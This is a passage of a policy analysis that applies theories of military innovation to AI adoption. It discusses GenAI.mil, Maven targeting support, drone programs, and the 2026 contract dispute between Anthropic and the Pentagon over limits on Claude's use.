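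Two militaries can also draw different conclusions from the same weapons. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on guided munitions, sensors and automated command in a project called Assault Breaker. Most American officials saw only better weapons for the war they already expected to fight, while Soviet theorists saw that linking sensors to accurate long-range weapons could change the character of war. Americans later called this idea the revolution in military affairs.

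Dima Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* shows that the United States had the information it needed. The CIA translated and circulated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974, but American intelligence still forecast that no combination of the new technologies would revolutionize warfare in the foreseeable future. The Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view. Israel followed yet another order, using the new methods in Lebanon in 1982 before it had a theory of them.

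Adamsky attributes these differences to national culture. He argues that American strategists tend to treat security as a set of engineering problems, while Soviet thinkers were more used to considering a system as a whole. In a review titled *Dima Adamsky, The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the sociologist Thomas Crosbie praises the puzzle Adamsky poses but finds his answer too rigid. A small group in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment grasped the Soviet argument, though its members were also products of American culture. Crosbie would look instead at the cultures of particular organizations. That would bring the explanation close to Horowitz's critical task, which also concerns what an organization believes its job is.

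Crosbie adds that Adamsky never settles whether the new theory of war was correct. Faster adoption isn't always better. Israel's armed forces later embraced the theory in fashionable language that few of their members understood, and Crosbie calls the results disastrous.

### Industry, infrastructure and prior knowledge

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argue that a military may want a weapon and be ready to reorganize for it, yet lack the industry to build it and the network to support it. Advanced drones require laboratories, test facilities and experience that manufacturers can't easily borrow from other fields, and using the drones requires organizational and infrastructural support. They examined surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which wait over an area before striking. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France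 had struggled to produce or adopt such systems. In a shorter article, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), they concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power or encourage conflict between countries.

Drones have since spread unevenly. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, Michael Kreuzer checks predictions he made in 2014. He was largely right that the most ambitious strategic drones would spread little and tactical drones would spread widely, but his forecasts about counter-drone technology and the rise of new exporters were much less accurate. The industrial argument works much better for large, complex aircraft than for small drones that soldiers can buy or assemble from commercial parts.

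A lack of knowledge can limit adoption even where equipment is easy to buy. In 1990 the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply valuable outside knowledge. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Research spending therefore produces discoveries and also helps the firm understand other people's. Their evidence came from American manufacturers, so applying their idea to armed forces is an analogy.

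Horowitz's data offer some indirect support for Cohen and Levinthal's view that relevant experience helps organizations adopt innovations. In one of his fuller models, a strong link to al-Qaeda was associated with about 6.5 times the odds of a group adopting suicide bombing. But the link measures access to groups that could teach the method, not how much the adopting group already knew, and some groups may have sought the link after deciding to adopt. Cohen and Levinthal's view matters most for established militaries, whose long experience Horowitz's theory treats mainly as an obstacle.

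### General-purpose technologies

Most research on military innovation deals with fairly narrow technologies, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. In *Engines of power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI affect armed forces differently. These technologies have many uses, keep improving and depend on complementary changes. Aircraft engines have both civilian and military uses but don't qualify as general-purpose, because their range of uses is too narrow.

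Factory electrification shows why the complementary changes matter. Replacing a central steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came once each machine had its own motor, which let manufacturers standardize the flow of work and expand their plants. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919, according to *Engines of Power* (2021), an earlier version of Ding and Dafoe's study.

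They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces in three ways. First, it leads to many separate military innovations, most of them hard to foresee. Second, it makes civilian industry more productive, so a country can make more and better weapons. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Third, its largest effects take decades, since forces have to retrain people, reorganize and wait for complementary inventions.

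Ding and Dafoe argue that, because these uses are so varied, militaries with strong links to a broad civilian industry should gain most. Civilian uses far outnumber military ones, so most of the investment and skilled workers are in the civilian economy. Armed forces need access to them for every application they want to adopt. Organizational capital may explain why a navy adopts radio before searchlights, but a country's electrical industry affects both.

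In 2018 Horowitz suggested that if military AI stayed close to civilian AI, it would probably spread faster and could narrow the gaps between militaries, although the cost of computing might prevent this. Ding and Dafoe counter that buying one electric generator didn't electrify an army. If the leading military powers also have the strongest civilian industries, a general-purpose technology may reinforce their lead.

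### Electricity in Britain and Russia

Many people in the late 19th century expected electricity to provide a war-winning weapon, and writers imagined destructive rays and shells that delivered electric shocks. Armed forces instead used it for many less dramatic purposes, including searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. On the dreadnought, electrical communications and range finders let one control center direct all the heavy guns at long range. Part of what Horowitz treats as a single battleship innovation was therefore an application of electricity, a much broader technology.

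Even leading militaries took decades to adopt new technologies fully. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy in 1914. Germany's air force did not get a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. British warships began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the battle fleet had director firing, which controlled the guns from a central position.

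Some of this delay fits Horowitz's theory. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Other difficulties came from the civilian economy. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while private employers offered people with similar skills about $100. The army also wired its coastal forts for direct current while industry was moving to alternating current. It eventually switched because a separate system was too expensive to keep.

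Ding and Dafoe use Russia as their example of a country whose military tried to electrify without a strong industry behind it. Russia sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies. It imported essential parts, such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make replacements when the First World War cut off supplies. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

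Russia's weakness in communications was plain at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where German forces captured 100,000 Russians. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Britain, by contrast, could call on civilian electrical engineers, and its radio intelligence tracked German communications at sea.

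Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been less open to new technology. To test those explanations, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which spread in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any abroad, and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. If poverty or military conservatism had been the main problem, Russia should have done badly with submarines too.

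This comparison doesn't hold the organization constant, because the disaster at Tannenberg happened to the army, while submarines belonged to the navy. The navy also had electrical problems, including reliance on German wireless equipment in the war with Japan in 1904–05. Submarines used electric power too, and Ding and Dafoe note in their earlier version that Russia depended on Germany for the submarines' diesel-electric engines. The case is good evidence that civilian industry mattered, but it can't show how much industry mattered compared with military organization.

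Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its widespread military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. AI could move faster because software can reach users over existing networks, without new wiring in every building. More than half of the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil within a year of its launch. But that figure is weak evidence of how long it takes to change jobs, units and doctrine, and changes of this kind caused much of the delay with electricity.

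### What each explanation predicts for AI

Nearly all of these explanations predict that a rich country with a large software industry, flexible armed forces and a dangerous neighbor will adopt AI quickly, so such a case does little to show which explanation is right. Cases where their predictions differ are more useful. The table applies each explanation to AI and gives an observation that would count against it.

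| Explanation | Distinctive prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Among militaries with similar money, industry and threats, those that reorganize most easily adopt the disruptive uses first. | Rigid forces reorganize around AI as quickly as flexible ones. |
| Threat and demand (Gilli and Gilli on suicide bombing) | Adoption speeds up when an enemy makes existing methods fail, even in rigid forces, and slows when the danger passes. | Forces under severe threat adopt no faster than similar forces at peace. |
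| Military culture (Adamsky) | Militaries with the same software and similar threats develop different ideas of what it is for. | They settle on the same uses and doctrine despite different cultures. |
| Industrial and infrastructural limits (Gilli and Gilli on drones) | Flexible forces adopt simple AI tools but stall on systems that need advanced manufacturing or large supporting networks. | States without those industries and networks adopt complex systems just as well. |
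| Absorptive capacity (Cohen and Levinthal) | Forces with earlier experience in software and data analysis learn fastest, even if they are old and large. | Newcomers learn as fast as experienced users of related technology. |
| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | Militaries with access to a broad civilian pool of AI engineers gradually pull ahead across many uses at once. | Militaries with weak civilian AI industries catch up across the whole range of uses. |

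## What does AI demand of a military that adopts it?

To apply adoption-capacity theory, an analyst has to estimate what an innovation costs and how much reorganization it requires. Neither estimate means much for military AI as a whole, so the theory works better when analysts apply it to one use at a time. An office can start using a program that drafts memos within days, while an air force that wants to fight with large formations of self-piloting aircraft has to rethink who flies, who commands and what it buys.

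### Two scenarios from 2018

Horowitz made a first attempt to answer this question in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, written when the Pentagon's best-known AI project tagged objects in drone video. He described two ways military AI could spread, depending on where the useful technology came from.

If civilian companies lead AI development, armed forces can adapt commercial products. Firms in many countries have reasons to copy a profitable algorithm, researchers often publish their work, and software costs little to reproduce. A country that got ahead would therefore not keep its lead for long. Horowitz compared this to the late-19th-century rivalry over steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, rather than to the two-sided race to the moon. Militaries that can't keep a lead in quality may compete on numbers. They would also compete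 on how well they organize around tools that everyone has, as Germany and France did with tanks and radios in 1940.

The most important uses may instead be specific to war or too expensive for most countries. Software that coordinates a large battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, and military versions of civilian tools need extra protection against jamming, hacking and false signals. Rivals would have to steal such software or work out its principles by watching it in action. Competition would then be concentrated among the United States, China and Russia, and whichever of them failed to reorganize would lose more. High computing costs could also keep most countries out, since training an advanced algorithm takes far more computing power than running it.

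### What has happened since

Civilian companies lead AI development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford University researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024.

The evidence on cost is mixed. The same researchers estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months, roughly a fivefold increase each year. Computing has become cheaper, as Horowitz pointed out in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, but prices have fallen much more slowly than the computing power used in training has grown. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and most defense ministries couldn't attempt it.

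A military can use AI without training its own model. It can pay for access to a company's model or download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released open-weight models. A military can run one on its own servers without the developer's help, but it still needs engineers and suitable chips.

Advanced AI has therefore turned out to be civilian and extremely expensive to create. A few companies make the leading models, but many armed forces can use them. For a military that buys its AI, the money requirement in the threshold rule depends on the price of access, a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on training.

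Horowitz's 2018 article dealt only with narrow, single-task AI, because he thought it was the kind most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. General-purpose models reached the battlefield much sooner. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, a commercial language model, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude worked through Maven Smart System and helped generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is similar to work for which Horowitz had seen no civilian equivalent. But Maven is defense software that draws on American sensors and intelligence, and a foreign military that licensed the same model would not get the software, the sensors or the intelligence.

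It is less clear whether first movers have lost their advantage. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models, which suggests that a particular model gives a military only a brief lead. Data and connections are harder to copy, so a lead in those could last longer.

### Sustaining and disruptive uses

A sustaining use of AI helps a military do an existing job faster or better. A disruptive use threatens high-status roles or changes the force structure, the mix of units and equipment a military maintains. The distinction depends on how the use affects the organization, not on how technically advanced it is.

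Horowitz describes Project Maven, the video-tagging effort that preceded today's platform, as a sustaining use of AI. Analysts spent less time watching footage, but pilots kept flying and nobody lost a route to promotion.

The X-47B was an experimental US drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. It might have led to a stealthy armed aircraft, but the Navy instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35 fighter. An armed drone might eventually have replaced some pilots, while the tanker lets them fly farther. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the Navy's choice. The Navy may also have needed a tanker more urgently, so the case is only suggestive evidence of such resistance.

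Disruptive uses of AI also require changes in personnel policy. Someone has to understand both military operations and the behavior of particular algorithms, and ambitious officers will avoid that specialty if it doesn't lead to senior command. Horowitz cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's finding that militaries adopt innovations by changing promotions to favor people with the new expertise.

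Imitation can further slow disruptive uses of AI. Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence showed that armed forces often copy the structure of more powerful ones even when it doesn't suit them. A small air force might therefore keep buying a handful of advanced jets when cheap drones would serve it better. Countries such as Australia and Canada, however, have a strong reason to replace people with machines, because they have money but struggle to recruit.

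A sustaining use of AI can also become more disruptive as it grows. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, a headquarters that used to handle far fewer would have to divide its work differently, even if every officer kept the same title.

### Six uses compared

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part is likely to fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has chosen the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The table's ratings are judgments of how demanding each use is relative to the others, since nobody has measured these demands on a common scale.

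| Use | Cost | Organizational change | Data needs | Dependence on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistants | Low: civilian customers pay for most of the development | Low at first, medium if offices redesign their work | Low for general drafting, higher for answers about internal matters | Medium: needs a secure network and access to files |
| Predictive maintenance | Medium: older vehicles may need new sensors | Low to medium: mechanics and supply staff change their schedules | High: needs years of consistent fault and repair records | High: a warning is useless if no spare part arrives |
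| Imagery analysis | Medium: the methods are commercial, but secure computing and labeling cost money | Low: analysts keep their role | High: needs labeled pictures of military objects in varied conditions | Medium: needs a steady supply of images |
| Targeting support | High: most of the expense is in joining up systems | Medium: headquarters change their pace and procedures | High: needs current information from many sources | Very high: relies on sensors, communications and firing units |
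| Terminal guidance on cheap drones | Low per drone: cameras and chips have civilian markets | Medium: units need new tactics, training and resupply | Medium: needs target images from a drone's viewpoint | Low: works on board after launch |
| Large autonomous formations | High in total, even with cheap vehicles | High: threatens pilots' roles and existing budgets | High and scarce: few real battles provide examples | High: must coordinate with crewed aircraft, satellites and other forces |

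Terminal guidance and autonomous formations both use AI to control drones, but they make very different demands on a military. A small army can add guidance software to drones it already flies and leave the rest of its organization largely unchanged. Large formations would have one person overseeing many aircraft, which Horowitz's later essay calls extremely disruptive for an air force like that of the United States. A formation's software also has to adapt as the enemy shoots down some of its drones, which civilian drone shows don't have to handle.

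Predictive maintenance looks easy to adopt by the standards of the original theory, because it is affordable and doesn't threaten anyone powerful. The main difficulty is inconsistent maintenance records. If one unit logs a broken pump under its part number and another writes "leaking again", the software can't learn much from either entry.

The threshold rule covers money and organizational capital. For AI, it should also include separate conditions for usable data and working connections to other systems. A rich, well-run military can eventually obtain both, but that may take years, during which a military with less money and better records could be ahead.

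### What money does not buy quickly

Labeled data are pictures, recordings or documents in which people have marked what the algorithm should learn to recognize. Commercial collections contain many pictures of cars and dogs but few of camouflaged rocket launchers. A military has to gather such pictures itself, sometimes within reach of an enemy, and find people who know the equipment well enough to label it. It also needs separate examples for testing. GAO notes that the test set must be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and must represent the data as a whole.

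Horowitz argues that the relevance of data matters more than the quantity. China's vast data on its population wouldn't help much in training algorithms for combat, while decades of war have given American forces relevant records on logistics, personnel and front-line operations. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because much of the recent American experience comes from fighting insurgents rather than another major power. Simulations can fill some gaps, but their quality depends on how well their designers understand the war they are simulating.

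Networks determine how much work a model can do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no interface through which other software could use its models, and that it couldn't work inside the official's inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it describes a common problem with buying a capable model and not connecting it to the software people use. Classified networks make the problem worse, because each one needs its own approved installation.

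Technical staff need security clearances before they can work with secret data, and the checks can take months. Companies pay them more than the military does, as they did when the US Army was trying to keep its electricians before 1914. Horowitz expected the shortage of AI specialists to ease as universities trained more of them, but new graduates still have to learn how a brigade or an air operations center works before they can build much that is useful there.

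Test ranges need land, airspace, realistic targets, permission to jam radio signals, and people who can design trials and interpret the results. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, to be held in conditions close to real operations. It missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The department had money and political backing, so the delay probably had other causes.

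Doctrine takes the longest to develop because people have to use a tool before they know what to write about it. Units try it, discover where it fails, argue about the lessons, and revise their training. If a supplier replaces the model in the meantime, some of those lessons may no longer apply.

### Depending on commercial suppliers

A military that adopts commercial AI needs a company outside its control to be willing to supply the technology on acceptable terms, and to keep supplying it. Carriers and battleships mostly didn't impose this requirement. A rifle keeps working even if its maker later opposes the war, but GAO found that one way agencies buy AI is as a service, with the vendor providing the capability and its outputs on an ongoing basis.

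Most AI companies seem willing to sell to the Pentagon. Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them, for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne counts among the biggest obstacles. The firms preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work developed, whereas traditional defense contracts fix the requirements in advance.

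A military also has to get better at buying AI over time. GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. They were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on testing and data rights. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

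In 2026 a disagreement over contract terms led the Pentagon to remove Claude, an AI model that its forces were using in wartime. Claude's developer, the US company Anthropic, had put it on classified networks through a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure software and cloud computing (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic signed its own $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

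Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude it on security grounds. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives these dates in its summary of a later court opinion.

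The Pentagon holds that suppliers must make defense software available for every lawful purpose, without further restrictions. It also made a security argument, and the majority of an appeals court agreed that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

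Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and it now also objects to how the government responded. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's latest court filing, in which it argues that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

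The disagreement is over who may set limits stricter than the law. Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" permits things that Anthropic's terms ruled out. Letting suppliers add restrictions gives a private company some say over how an elected government fights. Without that right, a company must either give up control over the most dangerous uses of its product or stay out of the defense market.

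The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her ruling allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic through a wider campaign against its business. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the department could continue to remove Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

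By then the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters on September 10, eight days after the 180-day deadline, that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven portion had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. Even on their account, removing one company's model took more than six months in a country with several other suppliers available.

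Michael also told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026) reported that officials wanted to avoid "vendor lock", which means depending so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too expensive.

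Of the eight companies, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell cloud computing and NVIDIA mainly sells chips, so the Pentagon has fewer leading models to choose from than the list suggests. Each additional model needs testing, legal review and people who know its weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its capacity for that work to match.

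## Why is adoption uneven inside the US military?

US defense appropriations reached roughly $1 trillion in 2026, the highest on record (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026). A general lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain why some American AI programs advance quickly while others stall. The programs also share an industrial base and political leadership, so comparing them controls for much of what differs between countries. They differ in price and in how much they disrupt existing jobs. If adoption-capacity theory is right, uses that don't change those jobs should spread first.

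### GenAI.mil and its user counts

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering its launch, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for Google, which supplied the portal's first model. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force soon made the portal their preferred AI platform.

Adoption capacity theory would predict that adoption starts easily, because commercial models are cheap to adopt and an officer who drafts a memo with Google's Gemini keeps the same job and boss.

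It is harder to say how far the portal has spread. Officials usually cite the total number of people who have used it, which was almost 1.7 million by the start of July, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Officials gave much the same total in late September, but that figure was probably old, because the total can't be lower than the 2 million weekly users that Graham reported.

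Usage figures are also reported inconsistently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million staff were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the same 1.5 million as daily users. Three months later, officials estimated that only half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. Estimates of the total workforce also vary. Rogelberg puts it at 3.5 million and some officials at 3 million, while Marcuse's percentage implies about 4 million.

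User counts also don't show whether people's work improved. Michael said that AI could cut the staff time for a mandatory report to Congress from 200 hours to five, though Rogelberg notes that the quality of the output remains unproven. If AI saved 195 hours on each of the roughly 1,400 reports that Congress required in 2020, the total would be 273,000 hours, or about a year's work for 137 people in a workforce of millions. Report writing is only one of many uses, but even a large saving on one task can make little difference to an organization of this size.

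Wide use also requires ongoing computing power, because every query uses some. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that neither the department nor industry had enough, Harper reported. Classified work is even more constrained because the department can't use commercial data centers to train models on classified data. Officials have therefore asked Congress to fund government-owned ones.

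### Maven's nine years

Maven took much longer to spread. The Pentagon started the project in 2017. The next year, after thousands of employees protested, Google announced it would not renew its contract. In 2022 an official blamed Congress for stalling the project's transition to new management (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). By 2025 demand had grown enough for the Pentagon to raise the ceiling on its Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

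James Mazol, another senior Pentagon technology official, told a conference that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, as Harper reported. Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran. The military's organizational capital is very unlikely to have doubled in eight months, so this growth fits the explanation based on threat and demand better than it fits Horowitz's. Supply also played a part, because the Pentagon was extending the platform to more commands at the same time.

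In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with a regular place in the defense budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps has begun building an organization around Maven. Each command must name someone to lead implementation, with support from a specialized task force. But when the Corps widened access in October, it had not yet published an updated implementation plan.

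Adoption is uneven even within Maven. Stanley said that the platform had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, then questioned whether the supply system could support fighting at that rate for months or years. He said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its logistics data all the way back to suppliers. The obstacle in logistics is the condition of the data and the number of systems that hold it, not career fears, since logistics officers have no more reason than targeting officers to think Maven threatens their careers.

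### The Apache and the Shadow

The Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones grew out of a promising wartime experiment. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade teamed drones from Task Force ODIN with Apaches from the 82nd Airborne Division. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said mission success rates rose from 80 percent for either aircraft alone to as much as 95 percent for the pair. His figures come from real operations, so differences in crews, targets and conditions may explain some of the increase.

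Steckler, who later flew in Army aviation and now works at the research organization GovAI, attributes the success to how the task force worked. It assigned armed and unarmed drones according to the mission. Some kept constant watch or relayed radio messages beyond the line of sight, which helicopters and ground troops could not do. The task force also kept changing its hardware and software as it learned.

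In 2014 the Army began placing Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command because it was retiring the Vietnam-era OH-58 scout helicopter and wanted something to fill the gap. The Shadow was familiar, and its manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could control it. The drone would find targets and mark them with a laser or similar device while the helicopter stayed behind cover. One officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give drone operators "a gun pilot mentality".

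The Shadow drone and the Apache helicopter were badly matched. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its link to the Apache's cockpit was awkward, and fixing it distracted pilots who were already busy. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow for surveillance, but Jim Lollar, a former operator who saw it move to aviation units, said those units regarded it as "just a liability".

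Some units began leaving their Shadow drones at home when they deployed, because they had better surveillance aircraft in the field. The Army continued the program until 2025 anyway, spending hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of working hours on it. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024 the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing, months after announcing that it would end the program. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people for persisting and reporting success, and that gave junior leaders no good way to report failure.

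In 2016, Major General Michael Lundy, who then ran the Army's aviation center, argued against buying many more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". His remark is good evidence of how senior aviators saw their critical task. The Apache–Shadow pairing didn't threaten manned aircraft, since the drone served the helicopter pilot. By Horowitz's reasoning, that should have made the pairing easy to adopt. On paper it was, as the Army reorganized squadrons around it and kept paying for it for a decade. But the helicopter-centered role that made the program acceptable also led the Army to choose the wrong drone. The case involves remotely operated aircraft with little AI, so it shows how the Army adopts a new kind of machine, not how it responds to AI in particular.

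### Replicator and LUCAS

The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to deliver several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each. Most of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, though they aren't equivalent weapons.

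Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason for the shortfall. The program had no budget line of its own, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, presented as a way to avoid creating new bureaucracy. But Replicator then had to rely on money from the services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. For the Switchblade, one office then managed the flying vehicle and another managed its munition.

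Limited American manufacturing capacity and rushed testing also hurt Replicator. The rushed testing left the Switchblade unready for the heavy jamming in Ukraine. The drones that did reach American units came with no new doctrine for fighting with them and no changes to how the units were organized.

LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, was adopted much faster. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were flying the drone in combat against Iran less than a year later. Its engineers had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed, so they knew the basic design worked in war. The company also sold the drone through a 2022 program created to speed up purchases of new technology. Steckler treats this as a lesson in the value of small, specialized firms.

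Both programs bought expendable drones for the same armed forces, so different effects on pilots' roles are unlikely to explain why one moved faster than the other. The purchasing route and the choice of design probably mattered more. But the tasks also differed, because Replicator had to deliver thousands of systems across several kinds of warfare, while LUCAS had to get one design into combat. SpektreWorks has yet to show how many it can build.

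### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight categories. He drew them from his Army service and interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He uses autonomous drones as his main case because they are among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt. The table matches each category with an example from his paper and with the two demands in Horowitz's theory. The matches to those demands are an interpretation, since Steckler builds on the theory but doesn't sort the obstacles this way.

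| Barrier | Example | Where it fits in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Neither: the technology isn't ready |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Organizational capital, especially the critical task |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one Switchblade purchase | Organizational capital: too many layers of decision-making |
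| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Neither: the obstacle is outside the armed forces |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that building drones without Chinese components costs 100 times as much | Financial intensity, though money can't create factories overnight |
| Testing and evaluation | The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 and became operational in 2019 | Mostly neither: testing costs money but mainly takes time |
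| Integration complexities | A warship captain postponed an AI update in 2024, unsure about using the system in combat | Organizational capital: missing doctrine and training |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Neither: leaders deliberately limit how forces use a weapon |

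Half of the barriers fall mostly outside the theory. The technical barriers are outside it because Horowitz measures adoption time from the demonstration point, which fully autonomous drones may not have reached. Even in Ukraine, where the pressure to remove the pilot is intense, drones still need at least one human operator.

Testing and oversight are different because they slow adoption on purpose. Skipping trials can get equipment into the field sooner, but when the United States did this with the M-16 rifle in Vietnam, the rifle often failed in marines' hands. Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep these checks but modernize them, partly because soldiers abandon equipment they don't trust. The theory is about whether and how fast a military adopts something, so it can't be used to distinguish useful delays from wasteful ones.

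In Horowitz's theory, politics is one reason a state might not try to adopt an innovation. In the American cases, however, the armed forces wanted to change and legislators prevented it. Members of both parties have fought to keep the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of warship, because building it supports thousands of jobs. Money committed to old equipment isn't available for new equipment, however large the total budget.

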